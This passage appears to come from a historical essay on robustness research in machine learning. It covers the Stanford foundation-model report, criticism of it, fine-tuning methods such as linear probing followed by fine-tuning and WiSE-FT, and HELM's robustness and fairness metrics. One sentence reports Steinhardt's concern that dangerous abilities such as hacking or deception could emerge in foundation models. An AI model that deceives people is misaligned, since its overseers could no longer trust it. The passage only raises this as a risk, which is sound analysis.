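Sang Michael Xie, Ananya Kumar, Rohan Taori, Tony Lee, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and Tatsunori Hashimoto wrote the report's section on robustness to distribution shifts. The computer science bibliography dblp lists all of them except Taori as authors of the original WILDS paper, its 2021 update or both. The case for pretraining thus came largely from people who had spent the previous year or two measuring how poorly standard training works under distribution shifts.

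The foundation-model report described a process with three data distributions instead of the usual two. A developer takes a model pretrained on broad data, adapts it with labelled data for one task, and then uses it on data that differ from the labelled ones. For example, a model could learn general features from satellite images of the whole world, learn to predict poverty from labelled images of Nigeria, and then work in Malawi, where labels are scarce. The main WILDS leaderboard had excluded outside data, so it allowed little use of this approach.

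The most striking evidence came from CLIP, which matched a standard image network's 76% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP was 6 points better on ImageNetV2, a new test set that closely imitates the original, and 35 points better on ImageNet Sketch, which has sketches instead of photographs. Bommasani and colleagues contrasted this with methods such as adversarial training and IRM, which had done little to narrow the accuracy gap between ImageNet and its variants. Using a larger model had not helped much either.

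CLIP's lead is hard to interpret. The standard network had trained on ImageNet's photographs, so sketches were new to it, while CLIP had trained on captioned images from the web, which presumably include many sketches. CLIP may have led because its broader training data left fewer kinds of image unseen, in which case its lead is little evidence of how well it handles the kinds it has not seen. A developer whose images resemble something on the web benefits either way, but a pathologist with tissue slides from a new hospital may not.

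Bommasani and colleagues cited other studies which had found that pretraining helped with corrupted images, satellite images of new regions and texts on new topics. They also noted that many older robustness methods work only for a narrow type of shift, while pretraining seemed to help with several types at once and did not require the developer to know the shift in advance.

### The shifts it would not fix

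The same section warned that foundation models were no panacea, and named spurious correlations and extrapolation as problems that would probably persist.

A pretrained model can pick up a shortcut from its broad data, from the labelled data for the task, or from both. The section's examples include surgical markings in medical photographs and habits of the crowd workers who write training sentences. Broad data help when a shortcut works in only part of the data, because the rest contains counterexamples. Earlier research had found that pretrained language models learn quickly from such counterexamples. But broad data can also introduce new shortcuts. For example, Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reports that when researchers gave GPT-3 an unfinished sentence that mentioned Muslims, more than six in ten of its completions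 contained violent language.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that larger models alone would not solve the problem, citing the 2020 study of overparameterization. That study is weak support because it enlarged the models while keeping the training data the same, whereas developers of foundation models increase both. Bommasani and colleagues also make a better, more general argument that if a shortcut predicts the label throughout the labelled data for a task, nothing in those data penalizes the model for using it, and broad pretraining does not guarantee that the model will ignore it.

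The second problem was extrapolation across time and to unfamiliar kinds of data. A language model does not learn about later events or changes in usage unless someone retrains it. Without further training, CLIP did much worse on satellite images, and pretraining on ImageNet gave large models little advantage on medical images. Three of the ten WILDS datasets, FMoW, PovertyMap and Camelyon17, use satellite or medical images. The strongest evidence for pretraining therefore came from everyday images, while some of the main doubts concerned fields that WILDS had included for their practical importance.

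Pretraining on images from the field was more promising. Bommasani and colleagues cited gains from continued pretraining on satellite images, and a few months later the same approach produced a large gain on tissue slides in the WILDS 2.0 experiments. The section did not settle whether developers of foundation models should favor diverse data, which may help with unexpected shifts, or specialized data, which may help more with a particular task.

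The robustness section does not mention group DRO or worst-group accuracy, although Sagawa and Hashimoto were among its authors. It cites the 2019 paper on group DRO for the problem of spurious correlations but not for the method. The section on inequity and fairness, which had other authors, covers groups that a model serves badly. It discusses speech recognizers that fail for speakers of African American English, and cites the 2018 study of users who leave a service as evidence that feedback loops can worsen inequity. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues had treated unequal performance and distribution shift as one problem. Two years later the report treated them as separate topics, though no one had announced that worst-group training had ended.

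Robustness also became less closely tied to safety and security. A section on AI safety dealt mainly with catastrophic risks from advanced systems, which it described as more speculative than the risks from distribution shift but far greater in magnitude. A section on security covered adversarial examples and reported that scale had so far done little to protect models against them.

### Objections to the name and the centre

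Liang and Bommasani organized a workshop on foundation models on 23 and 24 August 2021. No talk title in the programme Stanford CRFM published mentions distribution shift. The criticism that followed was mostly about the name and the research direction it implied.

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the workshop that the models were "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) objected to the suggestion that language models could be a template for all AI research, because they lacked any grounding in perception and action. He did not object to pretraining, which his group had used for detecting objects in 2014. In his experience, the field invested too heavily in whatever approach was current, so he thought universities should pursue many others.

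Other critics suspected that the new name would hide an earlier controversy. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about large language models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Tech Brew that people who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history. The linguist Emily Bender asked whether "don't" was a possible answer to questions about using the models, and worried that exaggerated claims for them would crowd out other kinds of research.

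Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, shared this last worry and called the name misleading, because software developers can rely on a real foundation such as an operating system. They gave examples of erratic failures. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Another model mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had attached a paper label reading "iPod". They also complained that the discussion of robustness ignored software engineering, and that the report never mentioned overfitting, by which they meant memorizing superficial patterns. The report's passage on spurious correlations does discuss much of this second point. Their doubts about what the models could do have proved less accurate than their doubts about reliability, since arithmetic and database queries, which they considered out of reach, are now routine.

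Jacob Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, thought that the Stanford researchers had identified the right themes but had not fully worked out their consequences. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) argued that if abilities emerge suddenly, dangerous ones such as hacking or deception may too. Homogenization would then slow the response, because a model that much else depends on is hard to change. His remedies included forecasting, anomaly detection and value alignment. He saw the main danger as new behaviour in the models, rather than the ordinary errors on unfamiliar data that WILDS measures.

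Bommasani and Liang replied in October 2021 that "foundation" describes a model's function and does not imply that the model is good. Liang had already told Tech Brew that these were "shaky foundations". The two agreed with Malik that grounding was important, and pointed to CLIP as a step towards it. They admitted that the new name might obscure earlier criticism of language models, but argued that the name made this criticism more serious, since a flaw in a foundation affects everything built on it. This is a fair defence of the word, but they did not answer Whittaker's point about what people would find when they searched for the term.

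They replied to the charge that the centre would crowd out other work by saying that attention to foundation models "need not displace or deprioritize other types of research". They added that many of the centre's members were sceptical of the models and that all of them also did research on other subjects. The claim that other research need not be displaced was partly a prediction, and the WILDS team's later work can help to test it.

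### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

A developer who adapts a pretrained model usually fine-tunes it, which means training all its parameters on the labelled data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) asked whether this preserves the robustness gained in pretraining. Liang was a coauthor, and Kumar had worked on the report's robustness section. The team compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer, or head. In the model f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where g_B computes the features and v is the head, linear probing changes only v, while fine-tuning also changes B.

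In a small invented example of what can go wrong, the inputs are pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the right output is x₁ + x₂. The model computes v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has already found the right feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so only v still has to be learned. The labelled data contain only the input (1, 0), with the answer 1, so x₂ is always 0 in training.

Linear probing sets v to 1, and the model is right for every input. Fine-tuning adjusts v and b₁ together until v · b₁ = 1, while b₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is always zero in training and gives b₂ no gradient. Many pairs of v and b₁ satisfy this condition. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant during training, so the starting value of v determines the result:

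| Starting value of v | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, after linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right output is 1 in both columns. In the first two rows, the model fits its training data perfectly but gives the wrong output whenever x₂ matters. Stopping earlier would not help, since v never reaches 1 on its way from 0 to 0.79 or from 2 to 1.82.

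Kumar and colleagues called this feature distortion and analysed it for networks with two linear layers, a feature layer B and a head v. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and Y the correct outputs. The training loss is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to B is 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient does not change the features along u. Fine-tuning therefore adapts the features only in the directions that the training data cover, but the same head has to work for both the changed and the unchanged features.

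They proved a lower limit on the resulting error, which holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (c / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the expected squared error on OOD data, w* contains the true parameters and k is the number of features. The factor σ_min(Σ) measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions that the training data do not cover. The pretrained features have an error of at most ε, and φ measures how far the head starts from its ideal value.

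If the features are perfect (ε = 0), linear probing reaches zero OOD error and fine-tuning from a random head does not. If they are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower ID error because it can correct the features where it has data. If they are very poor, the right-hand side becomes negative, so fine-tuning could also have lower OOD error.

The formula also suggests a remedy, making φ small before fine-tuning the whole network. The developer does this by first training the head alone. Practitioners had used this two-step procedure before, but not to improve robustness. Kumar and colleagues proved that it keeps the OOD error at zero if the features are perfect. They called this a first-cut result, since linear probing alone does equally well in that case, and they could not prove an upper limit on the error for imperfect features.

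### Ten tests

They then tried all three procedures on image networks pretrained with CLIP and other methods. Every choice of settings relied on ID validation data alone. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training data → test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL, a different collection of photographs | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
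| Entity-30, new subtypes of each class | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of each class | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet → four variants, average | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| **All ten OOD tests, average** | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| **Six ID tests, average** | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

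Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD tests. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to reproduce the original data. Kumar and colleagues had expected these exceptions because their theory concerns large shifts.

However, most of the seven-point average advantage came from three of the ten tests. Linear probing led by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 points each on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard network had misclassified. On the other seven tests, its lead averaged about one point. On DomainNet, linear probing also had higher ID accuracy (89.4% versus 84.5%), so that result does not show a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggested that the DomainNet training set, with about 20,000 images, might have been too small for fine-tuning.

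The evidence for the two-step procedure is stronger. The procedure matched or beat plain fine-tuning on all ten out-of-distribution tests and took about the same total computation. On Entity-30 it scored slightly below linear probing, but the difference was smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

FMoW, adapted from the satellite task in WILDS, is closest to the problems the group had studied before. On it, the two-step procedure raised accuracy by 4.8 points in Africa and Europe but lowered it by 4.7 points in North America. Accuracy on the two new continents was still 15 points lower than in North America, though part of that gap may come from harder images.

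Kumar and colleagues also checked whether distortion was the cause. When they chose the settings and stopping points for both procedures by OOD accuracy, which a developer could not do, linear probing still beat fine-tuning by 67.1% to 61.3%. Overfitting late in training therefore does not explain the gap. On Living-17, they measured how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, a small difference in the predicted direction. In the two-step procedure, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. Fine-tuning thus changed the real network's features almost as much for new kinds of animal as for familiar ones, whereas in the linear model, features outside the training directions do not change at all. The measurements best support the practical point that starting with a good head leaves the pretrained features largely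 intact.

All these figures are average accuracies. The test data in Living-17 and Entity-30 contain subtypes that were absent from training. For example, a model learns the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and is then tested on brown bears and polar bears. Kumar and colleagues called these subpopulation shifts, but none of the ten tests is one in the sense used for group DRO, where the proportions of known groups change. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, from the same year, also relies on a network's existing features, but it is meant to improve accuracy on the worst group.

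### Averaging two models

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues at the University of Washington, OpenAI, Columbia and Google had already approached the same problem differently in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). They started from CLIP's ability to classify images without labelled examples, by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The largest CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way and averaged 73.3% on five variants of the dataset. With a new last layer trained on ImageNet, it scored 85.4% on ImageNet but only 71.8% on the variants. A new last layer can therefore lose some of the original model's robustness even when the features stay fixed.

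Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model and then averages its parameters θ₁ with the original ones θ₀:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

They recommended α = 0.5 if the developer knows nothing about the coming shift. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging works here apparently because the fine-tuned model started from the original and stayed close enough to it for accuracy to remain high along the straight line between them. Why this happens was still an open question.

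WiSE-FT scored 4 to 6 points higher than earlier methods on the ImageNet variants and 1.6 points higher on ImageNet itself. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it gained 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 points on iWildCam, both WILDS datasets, and lost at most 0.3 points on data like those used for fine-tuning. The final model is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute.

Wortsman and colleagues found that tuning was difficult here too. Small changes in the settings strongly affected how robust a fine-tuned model was, and they could not identify the best settings from accuracy on the original task. Averaging two models in a fixed proportion makes the choice of settings less important. Their coauthor Hongseok Namkoong had proved results on DRO with Duchi in 2018, so the move from worst-case training to pretrained models also happened outside Stanford.

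*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) later applied the technique to language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. As fine-tuning continues, these models become more accurate on the first attempt but produce less varied solutions. Averaging an early and a late version keeps some of the accuracy and some of the variety. The aim is to solve more problems in several attempts, and distribution shift is no longer the main concern.

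### Who moved

Four of the 23 WILDS authors also co-wrote HELM: Liang, Tony Lee, Michihiro Yasunaga and Sang Michael Xie. Koh and Sagawa, who had led WILDS, did not, although HELM thanks Koh. There is no sign of a quarrel. Both had written for the foundation-model report, and Koh commented on a draft of Bommasani and Liang's reply to its critics.

Research on foundation models did replace much of Liang's earlier work, as Bender had feared would happen across the field. Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang* lists robustness among his past subjects, and open foundation models and rigorous benchmarking as his current focus. The centre may not have caused this change. The WILDS results, in which specialized methods rarely beat standard training, were already a reason to look for another approach.

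Sagawa continued to work on distribution shift until the end of her doctorate under Liang. DRO and WILDS were still the main subjects in the abstract of a talk that Princeton University announced during her final year. She also presented a new method for domain shifts that, unlike methods such as CORAL, does not try to make features identical across domains. But she and Koh took up foundation models as well. They worked with Wortsman, Ilharco and others to develop OpenFlamingo (2023), an open framework for training models on images and text.

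Koh is now an assistant professor at the University of Washington who works on reliable machine learning. According to AI2050's *Fellows Community*, a directory of researchers funded by Schmidt Sciences, his project aims to make models more trustworthy by having them rely less on what they store in their parameters.

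## HELM and what it counted as robustness, 2022

In 2022 developers tested their language models on whichever datasets they preferred. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and a model from the AI company Anthropic, for example, had no test dataset in common. CRFM wanted to put the main models through the same tests, and on 17 November 2022 it released Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM). Stanford CRFM's launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), gave transparency as the aim and compared HELM to a map that the centre would keep updating.

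*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) described HELM's design and first results. Its 50 authors included Xie, Kumar, Lee and Hashimoto, four of the seven people who had written about distribution shift for the foundation-model report a year earlier.

### Scenarios, prompts and models

A scenario is a list of test instances that represents a use case, such as answering questions about film scripts. Each instance has an input text and one or more reference answers. Liang and colleagues sorted scenarios by task, language and domain, where domain covers the kind of text, when it was written, and the people who wrote it or appear in it. They gave priority to tasks that ordinary users would encounter, which ruled out the MultiNLI task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Group DRO had its clearest advantage on MultiNLI.

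The 16 core scenarios, all in English, were:

| Task | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without a source text), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU |
| Information retrieval | two versions of MS MARCO |
| Summarization | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments |
| Other text classification | RAFT, a collection of 11 practical tasks |

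Another 26 scenarios looked more closely at particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

Liang and colleagues tested the models with few-shot prompting rather than training them on these tasks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, normally five, followed by a test question, and the model continued the text. For CivilComments, each example is a comment followed by "Question: Is the passage above toxic?" and the answer "True" or "False". The examples stayed the same for every test question in a run. The team repeated each run with three different sets of examples and used up to 1,000 test questions per scenario.

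HELM held the prompt fixed and compared finished models, whereas the main WILDS leaderboard had compared training algorithms on a fixed network.

HELM tested 30 language models from 12 organizations. Anyone could download 10 of them, 17 were available only through a restricted interface, and the developers of the other 3 gave the team special access. Google, which funded the work together with the AI2050 programme, had not made its largest model, PaLM, available for testing. The team treated every model as a black box that takes in text and returns text with probabilities. HELM raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had published results from 17.9% to 96.0%. This took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in charges for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time. All 30 models are far behind those of 2026, so the results are now useful mainly for showing what the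 benchmark could and could not detect.

### Seven metrics

Liang and colleagues decided what to measure by collecting the qualities that AI conferences list as research topics, such as accuracy, privacy and morality. They kept those they could measure without looking inside a model or knowing how it was made or what system it was part of. They also included what they could find out about the resources used to train each model.

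| Metric | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the usual score for the task, averaged over the test instances |
| Calibration | how far the model's confidence is from its share of right answers |
| Robustness | the score when the input contains typos and similar changes |
| Fairness | the score after changes of dialect, gender or names, and differences between groups |
| Bias | how unevenly the generated text mentions genders and races, or links them to occupations |
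| Toxicity | how much of the generated text an automatic classifier rates as toxic |
| Efficiency | time, energy and emissions |

HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of its seven metrics and 16 scenarios. Six of the missing pairs are in the two summarization scenarios, which have no scores for calibration, robustness or fairness. The other eight are bias and toxicity scores for four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no free text. HELM therefore has robustness scores for 14 of the 16 scenarios.

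Earlier benchmarks had mostly reported accuracy and left qualities such as toxicity to separate datasets. Measuring these qualities and accuracy on the same scenarios shows whether a model gains on one metric at the expense of another. Liang and colleagues pointed out that HELM's accuracy score is an average, so a model with a high score may still work poorly for a minority. Worst-group training had started from the same observation, but HELM's robustness score addressed a different problem.

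### The robustness score

Let m be the score for a single answer, which in the simplest case is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each test instance has an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and T₁, …, Tₖ are ways of changing the input. Then

Accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ m(model(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

For each instance, only the worst result over all versions counts. One of the "changes" always leaves the input as it is, so robustness can never exceed accuracy. In the core experiments there was just one other version, which the team produced automatically in four steps:

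1. Put the whole text into lower case.
2. Contract phrases, for example "it is" to "it's".
3. Try to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, using a list of common misspellings from Wikipedia. Many words are not on the list, so the actual rate is lower.
4. Replace each space with one to three spaces.

In a made-up example, the question "It is the longest river in Europe. What is its name?" might become "it's teh longest river in europe. what's its name?", with extra spaces between some words. This kind of test checks for invariance, because the correct answer, the Volga, stays the same.

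Suppose a model answers five questions in both versions:

| Question | Original | With typos | Counts towards robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | no |
| 3 | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | yes |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | no |

The model's accuracy is 60% on both the original questions and the versions with typos, but its robustness is only 40%, because it got just two of the five questions right both times. The robustness score therefore falls whenever a model's answers are unstable, even if typos do not lower its average accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, a model that guesses at random each time has an accuracy of 50% and a robustness of 25%.

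HELM defined the worst case differently from the group's earlier work, which used worst-group accuracy. HELM's robustness score takes the minimum over versions of each question and then averages over all questions. Worst-group accuracy takes the average within each group and then the minimum over groups. If 50 of 1,000 questions come from speakers of one dialect, and a model gets both versions of those 50 wrong and both versions of the other 950 right, its accuracy and robustness are both 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Liang and colleagues called HELM's measure "local" robustness because it covers only small changes to each test instance.

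At least one later proposal uses "robustness" in much the same way. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) adds naturally occurring variants of the inputs to several datasets and uses Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, to measure how sensitive models are to them. It recommends this metric for benchmarking and gives HELM as an example of a broad leaderboard.

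### Changes that reverse the answer

A model can pass the typo test by ignoring the question. If it always answers "yes", it is right on half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, with or without typos. To catch this, an evaluator has to test equivariance, which means changing the input so that the correct answer also changes and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

HELM had such tests for only two scenarios, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and the film reviews of IMDB. The tests used contrast sets, in which people rewrite test instances by hand, for example making a favourable review unfavourable while changing little else. Liang and colleagues knew of no general way to automate this. They applied the same formula as before, so a model had to get both the original and the rewritten version right.

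The contrast sets were much harder than the typos. GLM, a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University, was the most accurate on film reviews. Typos lowered its score by 1.7 points, but on the contrast set its score fell from 95.6% to 86.9%. Some weaker models nearly failed the contrast sets. EleutherAI's GPT-J had 55% accuracy but 3.6% robustness on BoolQ, and babbage, a small OpenAI model, had 52% accuracy and 8.6% robustness on the film reviews. A model that gives the same answer almost every time would produce this pattern, since it gets only one version right in most pairs.

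Liang and colleagues concluded that tests that change inputs automatically may underestimate robustness problems, and that a model is probably relying on irrelevant features if its answer stays the same when it should change. Contrast sets, which test for this, are the closest thing in HELM to photographs of waterbirds on land, and only two of the 16 core scenarios had them.

### Dialects, names and real groups

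One of the team's two methods for measuring fairness was another set of automatic changes, scored with the same worst-case formula. A program replaced words of Standard American English with equivalents from African American English, swapped gendered pronouns and terms such as "grandfather", or replaced first names and surnames with ones more common in another group. Where necessary, it changed the reference answer in the same way.

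Liang and colleagues made every word substitution they could, expecting this to exaggerate the differences between groups and so reveal problems. They did not think that swapping words imitated a dialect well. The method may also miss problems, because the altered text keeps the original writers' subjects and sentence structure, and a model may have trouble with other things that speakers of the dialect write.

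The second method compared accuracy between real groups, but most scenarios had no record of who had written a text or whom it mentioned. TwitterAAE, one of the additional scenarios, consists of tweets that earlier researchers had used census data to sort into African-American and white English. The score is the average number of bits a model needs to encode a byte of text, so a lower figure means better predictions. Every model did worse on the African-American tweets. The best one, Meta's OPT with 175 billion parameters, needed 1.506 bits per byte for the white tweets and 2.114 for the African-American ones, or 40% more. Some of that gap may arise because the African-American tweets are harder for any model to predict, a complication that Koh and colleagues had also found with photographs of wheat.

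These comparisons were closer to worst-group evaluation than anything HELM labeled robustness. The team reported each group's accuracy and left readers to compare the groups, without turning the comparisons into a score, because it held that the right measure of fairness depends on the use.

### Confidence

HELM also measured whether models recognize their own errors, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had asked for in 2016 and the WILDS scores had left out. The main figure is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers by the probability the model gave them and divides them into ten bins of equal size. If bin i holds nᵢ of the n answers, with average confidence p̂ᵢ and accuracy âᵢ, the error is

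ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) · |p̂ᵢ − âᵢ|

Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and only the third is wrong. With two bins instead of ten, the first two answers go in one bin, with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 100%. The last two go in the other, with an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 50%. Confidence and accuracy differ by 15 points in both bins, so the error is 0.15.

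The team also measured selective classification, in which the model may decline to answer when it is unsure. One score is the accuracy on the tenth of the questions where the model is most confident, and another averages the accuracy over every possible cut-off. In the example, the accuracy is 100% on the most confident answer, 100% on the top two, 67% on the top three and 75% on all four, an average of 85%. If the model halved all its stated confidences, its calibration error would rise to 0.375, but its selective classification scores would not change, because the order of the answers would stay the same. For a developer who only wants to pass the least certain cases to a human, the order matters more than the exact percentages.

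More accurate models were not always better calibrated. On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, accuracy and calibration improved together. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the more accurate models had larger calibration errors. The most accurate one, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had an error of 0.29. All models were poorly calibrated on CivilComments, with errors of at least 0.40. A model that is 90% sure of every answer but right only half the time has an error of 0.40.

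HELM's scenarios contain no deliberate shift, however, so its calibration scores don't show directly whether models stay confident on unfamiliar data.

### Why distribution shift was missing

Liang and colleagues wrote that HELM did not cover distribution shift, subpopulation shift or adversarial examples, though they considered these forms of robustness important. They cited WILDS as an example of work on the first two. They argued that testing for such shifts requires data with annotated domains or groups, as well as information about what the models were trained on. Testing for adversarial examples requires many queries, each based on the model's earlier answers, which was not feasible for 30 models. They also considered it relevant to test models by having people try to make them fail, but difficult to do at this scale.

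The point about training data is strong for new domains, because a hospital is new to a model only if the training data contain nothing from it. The HELM team had little information about the training data for most of the 30 models, with exceptions such as BLOOM, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. It could not rule out that some models had been trained on the test questions.

The argument is weaker for subpopulation shift. An evaluator can compute worst-group accuracy, which is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the groups, without knowing anything about the training data. This requires only group annotations, which HELM had for CivilComments and a few other scenarios. The lack of annotations elsewhere explains why the team could not report worst-group accuracy for every scenario, but not why it didn't report it for any.

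The team could also have created a shift between the labelled data for a task and the data a model is used on. In HELM, the labelled data are the five examples in the prompt, which come from the same dataset as the test questions. The team could have taken the examples from one domain and the questions from another without knowing anything about the pretraining data. It did not try this, though five examples may be too few for the difference to matter much.

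The paper has a long chapter on what was missing and what the field should work on first. Under metrics, Liang and colleagues gave priority to user experience, how closely a model's use of language resembles a human's, and whether a reader can trace where a statement comes from. For robustness, they wanted more realistic perturbations and more contrast sets. They said they had left out distribution shift and explained why, but did not name it among the gaps to close. The closest gap they listed was under missing scenarios, where they noted that language and the world keep changing while many models are hard to update, and asked for tests with texts from different periods.

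### CivilComments in a new role

One WILDS dataset did make it into the core scenarios. Liang and colleagues chose CivilComments for toxicity detection because it records which identities a comment mentions, and they prepared the data in the same way as Koh and colleagues. They scored it differently:

| | WILDS | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learns the task | training on labelled comments | five examples in the prompt |
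| Groups | 16, one for each identity and label | 8, one for each identity |
| Main score | accuracy on the worst group | average accuracy |
| Altered comments | none | typos; changes of dialect, gender and names |

Koh and colleagues separated the toxic and non-toxic comments about each identity to reveal failures that merging them can hide. If half of the comments about each identity are toxic and a model calls all of them harmless, its accuracy is 50% for every identity, but its WILDS score would be 0% because it misses every toxic comment.

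Most models did little better than chance. The best, text-davinci-002, reached 66.8%, three others reached about 61%, and the rest were at or below 55%. These figures are not comparable with those from WILDS, because the WILDS models had trained on the task.

Nearly all models did considerably better on comments that mention Christians than on those that mention Muslims. Anthropic's model, for example, scored 62.8% on the former and 54.7% on the latter. Models scored about the same on comments that mention Black people and those that mention White people until the team added typos. OPT's score then fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mention Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on those that mention White people.

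Liang and colleagues considered this result especially critical because unreliable moderation could silence people who are already marginalized. But OPT was guessing, or close to it, even without typos. A model that guesses independently on both versions of a comment gets both right a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly OPT's result for the comments about White people. The 8.8% is harder to explain by chance. On most of the comments OPT got right, the typos led it to a wrong answer. That would happen if it tended to answer "True" for the originals and "False" for the altered versions, or the reverse. So although OPT had little skill at the task, the low score is a sign of real instability that affected one group more than the other.

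The team found the difference only by computing robustness separately for each group, an analysis that HELM's own data made possible. The difference doesn't appear in the robustness score for all comments or in the plain accuracy for each group.

### How closely the scores agreed

For each scenario, the team calculated how strongly each pair of metrics correlated across the models. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in all scenarios. text-davinci-002 ranked first on all three, and it beat the other models on accuracy in more than 90% of head-to-head comparisons.

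Liang and colleagues warned that this correlation was in part "contingent on how we chose to measure robustness/fairness". Because the robustness score includes the answer to the original question, it cannot be higher than accuracy, so a model with low accuracy must also have low robustness. On question answering, most models lost between 5 and 10 points from the perturbations. If a set of models had accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%, and losses spread evenly and independently between 5 and 10 points, the correlation between accuracy and robustness would be 0.995, even though some models lost twice as many points as others.

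Liang and colleagues were not surprised that accuracy correlated with robustness, because earlier research on distribution shift had found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy often have a linear relationship. The correlation between accuracy and fairness surprised them, because several earlier studies had found a trade-off between the two. They did not think they had refuted those studies, which measured fairness differently and did not use few-shot prompting.

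Behind the strong overall correlation there were large individual drops. The following are some of the most notable (the scores are in percent, and the measure varies with the task):

| Scenario | Model | Original | After changes | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | TNLG v2 | 72.6 | 38.9 | typos |
| CivilComments | TNLG v2 | 60.1 | 40.9 | typos |
| CivilComments | text-davinci-002 | 66.8 | 46.3 | fairness |
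| RAFT | text-davinci-002 | 66.7 | 40.0 | fairness |
| HellaSwag | Cohere xlarge | 81.1 | 66 | fairness |
| MS MARCO (regular) | Cohere xlarge | 33.1 | 25.3 | typos |
| IMDB | GPT-NeoX | 94.8 | 91.2 | typos |

TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the largest in the study and the second most accurate overall. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and film scripts, it was the third most accurate model, but it lost almost half of its score when the text was altered with lower-case letters, contractions, misspellings and extra spaces. The paper's summary of findings presents this as a serious drop, which is inconsistent with its detailed discussion of question answering, where highly accurate models have especially large drops only on HellaSwag.

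Small drops can also change rankings when models' scores are close. GPT-NeoX lost less than four points on film reviews, but fell from second place in accuracy to outside the top ten in robustness. On HellaSwag, Cohere's model was 1.2 points ahead of TNLG v2 before the fairness changes and about two points behind afterwards. Someone who chose a model by accuracy alone would usually have got a robust one, but would have had to run the perturbations to find exceptions like these. HELM's maintainers later removed the perturbations.

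### Changing the prompt

Some of the largest swings in the study came from changes to the prompt format, which the robustness score does not cover. The score is based on perturbations that alter the text of a test instance but leave the format around it unchanged. Liang and colleagues tested format changes separately, on some of the models and scenarios.

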